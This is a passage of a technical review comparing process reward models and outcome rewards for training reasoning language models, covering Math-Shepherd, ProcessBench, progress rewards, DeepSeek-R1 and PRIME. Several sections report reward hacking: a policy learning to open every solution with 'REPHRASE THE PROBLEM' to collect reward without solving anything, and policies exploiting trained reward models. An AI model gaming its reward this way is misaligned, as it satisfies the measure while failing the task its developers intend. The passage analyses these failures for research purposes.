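| D, continued: 9 × 2 = 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes, given step 1 |

The labels catch C's multiplication error but miss B's confusion of area with perimeter. In D, two endings use the correct number of sides, four, and reach the right answer, which is enough to give the faulty step a hard label of 1. The next step, a correct multiplication, then gets a 0, so the hard labels place D's error one step too late. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar lag in checkers that work through a solution from start to finish. A mistake can look plausible where it occurs and become visible only through its consequences.

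These labels cost less than human labels, but they still take a lot of computing. A six-step solution needs 48 endings, and the public Math-Shepherd dataset has about 440,000 solutions, which would take some 21 million endings at six steps each. The survey of PRMs by Zheng and colleagues describes a later method, OmegaPRM, that looks for the first error by divide and conquer. It tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on, so a sixteen-step solution needs about four tests instead of sixteen. Systems that search over a tree of partial solutions get similar estimates from the branches they have already explored.

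### Reinforcement learning with the labels

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on worked mathematics solutions, then trained it using PPO with a reward from their PRM at the end of every step. They compared this with PPO using an outcome reward model, and with training the model to imitate its own solutions that reached the right answer.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
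|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| Imitate own right-answer solutions | 79.0 | 29.9 |
| PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| PPO with step rewards | 84.1 | 33.0 |

With the PRM also choosing among many sampled solutions at test time, accuracy rose to 89.1% and 43.5%. These scores are now only of historical interest. The comparison was an early sign that step rewards could help in reinforcement learning as well as in ranking finished solutions, though their advantage over outcome rewards was modest, at 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) put the usual gain from automatically labeled PRMs in reinforcement learning at only 1–2%, and said this raised serious doubts about their usefulness.

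### Why the labels measure usefulness

Completion labels estimate value, so they can mislead in both directions: the completer may rescue a wrong step or spoil a right one. If each ending succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$P(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, a step has a 57% chance of being labeled correct. A correct step on a problem that is hard for the completer might have $p = 0.1$, and so might a serious error that the completer occasionally repairs. The correct step would be mislabeled 43% of the time and the error 57% of the time. Sampling more endings gives a better estimate of $p$, but it doesn't separate the two cases because $p$ is the same for both.

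More endings can make hard labels worse. At $p = 0.1$, the chance of at least one success rises from 34% with four endings to 81% with sixteen, so more wrong steps are labelled correct. *Math-Shepherd* reports a small check on 160 steps that the researchers marked by hand. The hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four endings, and agreement fell with more endings because of these false positives.

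### Finding the first error: ProcessBench

An accuracy of 86% may not be good enough to train on, because the errors are not spread evenly. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that shows where they concentrate. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from four collections ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through MATH to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The task is to identify the first wrong step in each solution or say that there is none.

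One problem asks for the whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n° = \cos 568°$. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180° - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign. The correct response is to name that step. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the reference marks. Three of them had to agree, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three agreed even after five had marked them.

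In the annotations, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that had at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These percentages do not carry over to current systems, because the models date from 2024 and the definition of an error includes missing justifications, which hard problems give more room for. Completion labels get worse as problems get harder because they treat every right answer as evidence that the step before it was sound, and on the hardest problems about half of the right answers came with faulty reasoning.

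ProcessBench scores a checker by the harmonic mean (F1) of two accuracies, how often it finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a flawless one. The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low, so a checker that approves everything scores poorly. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.9 on GSM8K but only 23.8 on Omni-MATH, where it passed 73.0% of the flawless solutions and located the first error in 14.2% of the flawed ones. Zheng and colleagues blame both right answers reached by faulty reasoning and the labels' dependence on the completer, which makes the labels less informative about solutions from other models.

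### The Qwen experiments

Math-Shepherd's PRM was also built on an older base model, which could account for part of its low score. The Qwen team's comparison of label sources, in which human labels produced a much better error-finder than completion labels, removes that explanation because every PRM in it started from the same model. Zhang and colleagues also labeled one set of 860,000 solutions twice, once by completion with eight endings per step, and once by asking a 72-billion-parameter general model to judge each step. The F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

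| Source of step labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

On the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, labelling steps by completion gave the best labels of the three methods, better even than human labels. It was no longer the best on MATH, and it did very badly on olympiad problems. This fits the annotators' finding that solutions with right answers but faulty steps are rare on GSM8K and common on Omni-MATH.

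The PRMs did worst on solutions that had a right answer but a faulty step. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the wrong step in only 3.8% of such cases in ProcessBench, while the same model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. These averages give the four collections equal weight, although GSM8K supplied only seven such cases. In over 40% of the solutions Zhang and colleagues examined, Math-Shepherd's own PRM gave its lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer. When solutions are ranked by their lowest step score, such a PRM works much like an outcome model.

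Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the eight endings had to succeed for a step to count as correct. The PRM was best when one success was enough and got worse with every increase, even though a stricter threshold might be expected to exclude wrong steps that reached the right answer by luck. A likely reason is that on hard problems many correct steps lead to few right endings, so a strict threshold labels too many of them as wrong.

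Combining two imperfect sources of labels did help. The team kept a solution only if the completion labels and the model judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used the same filter on a larger collection, averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench and found 53.9% of the faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer. It beat the PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, though that dataset is smaller and covers only MATH problems.

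The filter would remove all of attempt B from the training data, because a good judge would mark the first step wrong while the completion labels mark it correct. The PRM then no longer learns from this example that such a step is fine, but it doesn't learn that the step is wrong either.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score on ProcessBench, although the newer method did better on the MATH problems. But even in 2024, a general reasoning model was a better checker than the specialised PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini, given only a prompt asking it to find the first error, averaged 87.9. It could work through the solution at length before giving a verdict, while a typical PRM outputs a score immediately.

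### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues, at Google and Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Math-Shepherd that the chance of success matters, but proposed rewarding how much a step changes it. They argued that step rewards should not measure correctness if the aim is a policy that gets more answers right, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover a solution.

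Rewarding a step by the chance that completions from it reach the correct answer can backfire badly. When Setlur and colleagues did this in one experiment, the policy learned to open every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and then often failed to solve the problem. A capable completer is as likely to answer correctly after that line as before it, so the line earns a high score without contributing anything.

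Let $Q^\mu(s_h, a_h)$ be the probability that a model $\mu$ reaches the right answer if it continues from the partial solution $s_h$ after the step $a_h$. The *progress* that the step makes is its advantage, the probability after the step minus the probability before it:

$$A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = Q^\mu(s_h, a_h) - Q^\mu(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

When the reward for a step is the change in the completer's chance of success, rephrasing the problem earns about zero. In the fence example, where that chance starts at 0.75, D's first step lowers it to 0.25 and earns −0.5, even though its hard label was 1. But lucky errors are still rewarded. B's wrong first step raises the chance to 0.875 and earns +0.125, as much as A's correct one.

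In training, Setlur and colleagues add the progress term to the ordinary outcome signal, so that the effective reward for a step is

$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h, a_h)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. The model $\mu$, which they call the *prover*, has to be a different model from $\pi$. If the two were the same, the reward would equal $(1+\alpha)Q^\pi$ minus $\alpha$ times the chance of success before the step. That last amount is the same whichever step comes next, so on average it has no influence on which steps training favours. What remains is the outcome signal, multiplied by a constant.

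The prover also has to be of middling strength. A very weak one fails from almost everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from almost everywhere, so in both cases the differences are close to zero. One way to build a suitable prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and count a success if any try is right, which turns a success probability $Q$ into $1-(1-Q)^K$. Take a step that raises the policy's own chance from 0.1 to 0.2:

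| Tries allowed | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The step stands out more clearly with four tries than with one, and is nearly hidden with 32. Four was also the best setting when Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide a search at test time. Their theory has a second condition: the prover must not disagree too strongly with the policy about which steps help, or the two parts of the reward will conflict.

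The reinforcement learning experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained and tested on MATH. A separate network learned to predict progress, so the prover did not have to run during training. Policies trained with progress rewards ended at least 6 percentage points more accurate than policies trained with outcome rewards alone, and reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth to one-fifth as many training iterations. The smaller model was the better prover for both policies, although the policies soon overtook it.

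The efficiency figure counts only training iterations. It leaves out the completions needed to train the progress network, about 20 for each of 300,000 partial solutions, or six million per policy. After training on outcome rewards, the 2-billion-parameter model produced less varied solutions, and with 64 or more tries per problem it solved fewer problems than before reinforcement learning. Training with progress rewards also avoided this loss, probably because a useful step still earned credit when the rest of the attempt failed.

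These gains are much larger than Math-Shepherd's and are good evidence for using progress as a training signal, but they are all gains in final-answer accuracy. Setlur and colleagues did not measure whether the steps became sounder, and their reward gives no reason to expect this when a wrong step helps the model reach the right answer.

### ProcessThinker: completions during training

*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to questions about videos, without a PRM. The current policy generates the completions during reinforcement learning, so the scores are updated as the policy changes. There is also no reward model whose mistakes the policy could learn to exploit.

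The starting model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes video and text. It first learned to put tags around each step by imitating 19,000 rewritten traces. Reinforcement learning then used 1,250 questions. For each one, the policy writes four attempts, and from the end of each step it writes four continuations. If $c_i$ is the share of continuations after step $i$ that reach the right answer, the process reward for an attempt with $K$ steps is

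$$R_{\text{proc}} = \frac{1}{\min(K, 6)} \sum_{i=1}^{\min(K,6)} c_i$$

GRPO then uses this average as the reward for the whole attempt. Every token in an attempt therefore gets the same advantage, as with an outcome reward, even though the system scores each step separately. The average still ranks attempts more finely than an outcome reward does, because an attempt that goes wrong at the end can score higher than one that goes wrong at the start. ProcessThinker replaces any average below 0.5 with a small penalty.

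Wu and colleagues compared three rewards, all with the same extra points for correct formatting. The scores are percentages of right answers, and the average covers four benchmarks. The largest gain was on VideoMathQA, which tests mathematics presented in videos.

| Training | VideoMathQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.20 | 56.30 |
| Imitation of tagged traces only | 23.57 | 53.83 |
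| Then outcome reward only | 27.86 | 57.55 |
| Then outcome and process rewards | 27.86 | 57.91 |
| Then process reward only | 31.67 | 59.72 |

"Process only" training still uses the known answer to decide whether each continuation counts as a success. The comparison is between a single right-or-wrong result for the attempt as written and an average of up to 24 such results for ways it might have ended.

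Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are too sparse for long reasoning. That would explain why the outcome-only policy came last of the three, but not why the mixture scored only 0.36 points higher despite including the process reward. The amount of sampling may also have caused the differences, because scoring the steps takes up to 96 continuations per question on top of the four attempts, and there was no outcome-only run with a comparable number of attempts. The differences are also so small that confirming them would take repeated runs, and Wu and colleagues report a single figure for each benchmark.

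The analysis by Setlur and colleagues suggests another reason for caution, because ProcessThinker's policy acts as its own prover. Their argument that this adds nothing does not apply directly, because ProcessThinker rewards the average chance of success rather than progress, and extra samples can reduce noise even when they add no new information. But rewarding the chance of success led to the rephrasing habit. An attempt that ends badly can raise its average by opening with a few harmless steps, and the cap of six steps only limits this gain.

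Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy and depend on where the trace is cut into steps, and that generating the continuations may cancel the savings from using so few questions. In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang notes that feeding the text of a partial solution back into a model also adds noise, because it does not exactly restore the state the model was in when it wrote that text.

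One stated purpose of ProcessThinker is to make reasoning more consistent from one step to the next. The experiments measured only answer accuracy, so a trace with attempt B's mistake would have counted as a success in both training and the final test.

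## DeepSeek-R1's rejection of step-level rewards and the PRIME alternative

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics. Its developers had tried PRMs and abandoned them. They knew the method well, since Math-Shepherd's first author, Peiyi Wang, was one of R1's core contributors. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*, explains the decision in one paragraph of an appendix on unsuccessful attempts.

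### What outcome rewards achieved

The clearest test of outcome rewards was R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first training it on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO compared them. DeepSeek rewarded each attempt for a right answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but not for the content of the reasoning.

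R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates. R1, which had several more stages of training, reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. R1-Zero's traces also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had started to revise its own work, although none of its reward was specifically for doing so.

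These results measure the accuracy of final answers. DeepSeek did not report how many of the reasoning steps were sound, and it left proofs out of the training problems because a proof's correctness is hard to determine.

R1's later training included two rewards that depended on the reasoning trace, but neither checked whether a step was correct. One was the share of words in the intended language, added because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese. The other came from a safety model that evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek also had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational first-person style and used these as a pattern for R1's training examples. This is partly why R1's traces can sound like someone thinking aloud. The company says it did this mainly for the user's experience, and concedes that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users".

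### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek objects that steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether a step is correct is also hard, because labels from models may be poor and labels from people do not scale. DeepSeek also considers it inevitable that a policy will learn to exploit a trained PRM, and retraining the PRM to keep up takes computing power and complicates training.

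The complaint about labels fits ProcessBench's results, where completion labels did badly on hard problems. Long traces make the labeling problem worse. *DeepSeek-R1* makes a related point about PPO's value network, which has to predict the final reward from a partial solution even though a model that reflects on its work may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. Suppose an attempt at the fence problem begins "3 × 6 = 18. Wait, that's the area. The perimeter is 2 × (3 + 6) = 18." The first step is wrong, but the attempt explicitly corrects it, and a checker that stops at the first error would fail the whole attempt.

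The paper offers less evidence for the claim about exploitation, since its one documented case of reward hacking involves a helpfulness reward model rather than a PRM.

DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their advantages were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It also gave up on using tree search in training. DeepSeek does not report the size of the PRM, the source of its labels, the policy it trained, or any scores or training curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether the idea failed or only that particular PRM. The policy may also have been too weak. DeepSeek places the attempt in the early stages of the project, and in its early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, no kind of reinforcement learning brought meaningful gains on AIME. DeepSeek also says that its failures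 do not show that such approaches can't work.

R1 showed that outcome rewards are enough to reach very high answer accuracy with a strong base model. DeepSeek published no comparison with step-level rewards, so R1's results don't show that step-level rewards would have done worse.

### Does outcome supervision need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, ICML 2025) shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision does not need vastly more examples than process supervision.

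They describe an attempt as a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$ of states and actions, where $H$, the *horizon*, is the number of steps. Each step earns a true reward $r^*(s_h, a_h)$. The learner receives every one of these rewards under process supervision, but only their total, $R = \sum_h r^*(s_h, a_h)$, under outcome supervision.

A learner that sees only totals can still guess the step rewards. It collects $n$ trajectories with some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ and picks, from a class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the one whose sums best fit the totals:

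$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \Big)^2$$

It then treats $\hat r$ as if it were the real thing and trains on it with any method that expects step rewards. The danger is that $\hat r$ fits the trajectories of $\pi_{\text{off}}$ while training produces a different policy $\pi$, which may go where $\hat r$ is wrong. How bad this can get depends on *coverage*, meaning how much more often $\pi$ does something than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did. Writing $P_\pi$ and $P_{\text{off}}$ for probabilities under the two policies, there are two ways to measure it:

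$$C_{\text{traj}} = \sup_\tau \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\text{off}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \sup_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{P_\pi(s_h = s,\; a_h = a)}{P_{\text{off}}(s_h = s,\; a_h = a)}$$

$C_{\text{traj}}$ compares whole trajectories, while $C_{\text{sa}}$ compares single steps. For example, a task might have one state per step and two possible actions, where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ chooses either action with equal probability and $\pi$ always takes the first. Each step $\pi$ takes is then twice as likely under $\pi$ as under $\pi_{\text{off}}$, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. The full sequence of $H$ steps is $2^H$ times as likely, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 2^H$, which is over a million for 20 steps.

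Process supervision needs an amount of data that grows with the small number, $C_{\text{sa}}$. Researchers had generally assumed that outcome supervision would need to pay for the big one. The main theorem says that it doesn't. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}}) \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

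where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected reward according to $\hat r$, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. For a given accuracy, $n$ has to grow like $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$. In the coin-toss task with 20 steps, that is 16,000 where the older kind of bound has a million, and doubling the number of steps multiplies the first figure by eight but squares the second. This is what "no harder up to polynomial factors in the horizon" means.

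Errors in $\hat r$ could cancel if it overrated one step and underrated the next by the same amount, and the totals would still look right. The proof relies on trajectories that pass through the same state. If many different beginnings lead to that state and many different endings follow from it, the error in each beginning has to cancel against the error in every ending. This is possible only if the error is nearly the same for every beginning, and then it also cancels in new combinations of beginnings and endings that $\pi$ might produce.

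### What the theorem leaves open

The bound may be far from practice. Jia and colleagues say that their results may still contain unnecessary powers of $H$ and leave removing them to later work. If each token counts as a step, a trace of 10,000 tokens gives $H^3 = 10^{12}$. The theorem also bounds the number of examples needed, not the computation. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the learner can find the best fit. Jia and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. That may be right, but developers have to train with existing algorithms, and GRPO does not fit step rewards to totals.

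A deeper difficulty with text is that a language model's state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Attempts A and B both arrive at "18", but A's text contains 2 × (3 + 6) and B's contains 3 × 6. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that $C_{\text{sa}}$ then essentially becomes $C_{\text{traj}}$. Their comparison between outcome and process supervision still holds, but both may need an impractically large amount of data.

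The theorem also doesn't guarantee sound traces. It assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards one cares about. Someone who wants B's first step to count as an error needs B's total to be lower than A's, but a check of the final answer gives both a 1. That check is a valid total only for step rewards that don't count B's first step as an error. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to a policy's expected total, not to the reward of any particular step.

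A further result in the paper supports the proposal by Setlur and colleagues to reward progress, the change a step makes to some model $\mu$'s chance of success. When the next state follows directly from the action, as it does in text, and the only reward comes at the end, the progress of the steps adds up neatly:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h, a_h) = R - V^\mu(s_1)$$

Here $V^\mu(s_1)$ is the chance of success before the first step, which is the same for every attempt at the problem. A policy that maximises total progress therefore also maximises the outcome, whichever model $\mu$ is. Rewarding the chance of success itself does not guarantee this, and Jia and colleagues prove that it sometimes leads to a worse policy. The policy that learned to keep rephrasing the problem showed a similar failure in practice.

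### Step rewards from final answers

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) agree with most of DeepSeek's diagnosis, namely that steps are hard to define, that labels are expensive, and that a PRM that stays fixed while the policy changes is prone to reward hacking. Their method, PRIME, is meant to avoid these problems. They announced it a few weeks before R1 came out, but the full paper, from February 2025, cites DeepSeek's difficulties as a reason to use it.

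PRIME's reward formula comes from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. It uses two copies of a language model. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. The other copy, $\pi_\phi$, becomes the reward model, and its score for a complete solution $y$ is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

with $\beta$ a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. The score is high if $\pi_\phi$ finds the solution more probable than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Training uses only the outcome $r_o(y)$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, with $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the predicted probability of a right answer.

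The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per token:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_t r_\phi(y_t), \qquad r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

These terms are the token rewards. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, its reward is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about +0.020. If training has lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.035.

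One could split a total among tokens in any number of ways, so this particular split needs a justification. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ token rewards, which equals $\beta \log \big(\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\big)$. Now let the reference model finish the partial solution $y_{\le t}$ in every possible way $z$, and average $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ over the results:

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t}) \, \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}) \, \pi_\phi(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

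The reference probabilities of $z$ cancel, and the $\pi_\phi(z \mid y_{\le t})$ add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[ e^{r_\phi(y_{\le t},\, z)/\beta} \big]$$

So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the solution might continue. Math-Shepherd estimates a similar quantity by writing out completions, but here it comes directly from the two models' probabilities. The reward for a token is $q_t - q_{t-1}$, which is again the progress made by that token. Yuan and colleagues show that $q_t$ always lies between Math-Shepherd's two labels for a step. It approaches the mean over completions (the soft label) when $\beta$ is very large and the best completion (the hard label) when $\beta$ is very small.

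The equation holds exactly for any two language models, trained or not, but it averages the reward model's own score. The token rewards therefore follow the real chance of success only to the extent that the reward model would score all the unwritten completions correctly.

The fence problem shows what an ideal reward model would do. Suppose its scores for right and wrong answers differ by 1, and the reference model succeeds as often as the completer did in the earlier example.

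| Step | Chance of a right answer | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| A and C: 2 × (3 + 6) = 18 | 0.75 → 0.875 | +0.008 |
| B: 3 × 6 = 18 | 0.75 → 0.875 | +0.008 |
| D: 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.75 → 0.25 | −0.055 |
| D, continued: 9 × 2 = 18 | 0.25 → 0 | −0.931 |
| C, continued: 18 × 2 = 38 | 0.875 → 0 | −0.993 |

B's confusion of area with perimeter receives exactly the same reward as the correct first step. Because $\beta$ is so small, the scores behave much like hard labels, so D's real mistake is penalized only slightly, and nearly all of the penalty falls on the correct multiplication that rules out a recovery.

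The implicit PRM is attractive because it takes less computation to train. Yuan and colleagues calculate that labelling steps by completion takes about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model. Their implicit PRM was still better than their own reimplementation of Math-Shepherd at choosing among 64 solutions to MATH problems, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to its training brought no improvement. That test measures only whether final answers are correct, so it doesn't show that the model can find a wrong step.

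Other researchers have also tried to derive step rewards without step labels. Zheng and colleagues' survey of PRMs lists several methods, including FreePRM, which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is correct, and SPARE, which labels steps using a reference solution.

### The PRIME training loop

PRIME trains the reward model and the policy together. Both start as copies of the same model, which also serves as the reference, so at first every token reward is zero. Each round then goes as follows:

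1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers. For programming tasks, the outcome is the share of tests passed.
3. The procedure drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
4. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions, then trains on their outcomes.
5. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the token rewards with the outcome.

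For token $t$ of solution $i$ that advantage is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t} \big[ r_\phi(y_s^i) - b_\phi \big] + r_o(y^i) - b_o$$

where $b_o$ is the average outcome of the other solutions to the same problem, $b_\phi$ is the matching average for token rewards, and $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of rewards that come much later. Unlike the GRPO advantage with an outcome reward, this one varies from token to token.

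Updating the reward model was essential. When Cui and colleagues kept it fixed, it got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the policy changed, while an updated one got better. A reward model they had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions also did worse than a plain copy of the starting policy. They suspect this is because the copy learned only from solutions the policy wrote during training.

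### How much PRIME gained

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, after a round of imitation training. One run used only outcome rewards and the other used PRIME, each for 240 updates. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Outcome only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
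| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 38.1 | 41.0 |

Cui and colleagues report an average of 36.9 for the outcome-only run, which would make the gain 4.1 percentage points. But the seven scores they list average 38.1, so the gain is 2.9 points. Adding PRIME to other reinforcement learning methods raised the average by 1.7 points with GRPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE (a simpler method) and 3.6 with PPO.

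Each update took 28% longer with PRIME (680 seconds, compared with 531 without it), so the same number of updates required more computing. PRIME still reached the same reward on the training problems in about half the time, because it needed only 40% as many updates. On the tests, the two runs may have been roughly level at equal time. PRIME would have completed about 187 updates in the time outcome-only training took to complete 240, and its test average was 36.5 after 160 updates and 41.0 after 240. In longer runs of 800 updates, however, PRIME stayed ahead, by 3.7% according to the paper.

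PRIME has a much bigger speed advantage over methods that sample completions during training. In a small test, PRIME completed 96 updates in 1.2 hours, compared with 13.9 hours for VinePPO, one of these methods, and reached about the same accuracy (18.8% against 18.4%).

It is harder to say why PRIME helps. The obvious explanation is better credit assignment, but one of the paper's own comparisons casts doubt on it. Cui and colleagues tried using the reward model's partial sums as a baseline, the way PPO uses its value network, instead of using its scores as rewards. Without discounting, the two advantages for token $t$ are

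$$r_o(y) - q_{t-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

Using the scores as a baseline and using them as rewards differ only by $r_\phi(y)$, the score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. The average test score was 36.0 with outcomes alone, 36.6 with the baseline, and 37.8 with the scores as rewards. Most of that small gain therefore came from a term that doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones. Perhaps a graded score for the whole solution is useful in itself, for instance because it distinguishes between two right answers. No variant in that comparison added only the whole-solution score, so the contribution of the token-level detail remains uncertain.

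### Which of DeepSeek's objections PRIME meets

PRIME scores tokens, so it avoids the problem of defining a step. It also makes it practical to retrain the reward model in every round. Its experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they don't directly contradict DeepSeek's experience at a much larger scale.

PRIME never checks whether individual steps are correct. Cui and colleagues list "spurious solutions", which reach a right answer by a wrong process, among the drawbacks of outcome rewards, but their reward model learns from the same check of the final answer, which attempt B passes. They also note that PRIME can be seen as *potential-based reward shaping*, an older technique that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. So if outcome rewards give neither A nor B an advantage, ideal PRIME rewards don't either. The paper evaluates its reward model on how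 well it separates right solutions from wrong ones, and its policies on their answers, so it provides no evidence either way on whether the traces became sounder.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) uses the same formula to score an agent's whole actions, such as a move in a puzzle, rather than individual tokens. It trains the reward model on which of two attempts was better instead of on right and wrong answers.

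### Published recipes in 2026

Developers of open models have mostly followed R1. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a mid-2026 podcast episode with a written summary, Lambert and Timbers credit R1 with making large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable outcome rewards the main driver of training. Both researchers had worked on open models at the institute Ai2. None of the recipes in the written summary includes a PRM.

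The stage that follows changed in 2026. Several developers now train separate specialist models, for example in mathematics, programming and tool use, and then merge their skills into one general model. According to Interconnects, they do this because training on everything at once eventually improves one skill at the expense of another, and because separate teams can work on separate specialists. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash introduced a new way of merging in January, with about six specialists. DeepSeek V4 (April) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (June) used more than ten.

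The method is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. "On-policy" means that the general model, the student, writes its own solutions, where older forms of distillation have it imitate texts written by the teacher. At each token of the student's solution, the specialist for that kind of problem supplies its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then reduces the gap between student $\pi_\theta$ and teacher $\pi_T$, measured by the *reverse KL divergence*:

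$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(a \mid s_t)}$$

In effect, the reward for a token $a$ that the student has written is $\log\big(\pi_T(a \mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\big)$. If the student gave the token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.5, the reward is +0.92. If the teacher gave it only 0.05, the reward is −1.39. If both models gave it the same probability, the reward is zero.

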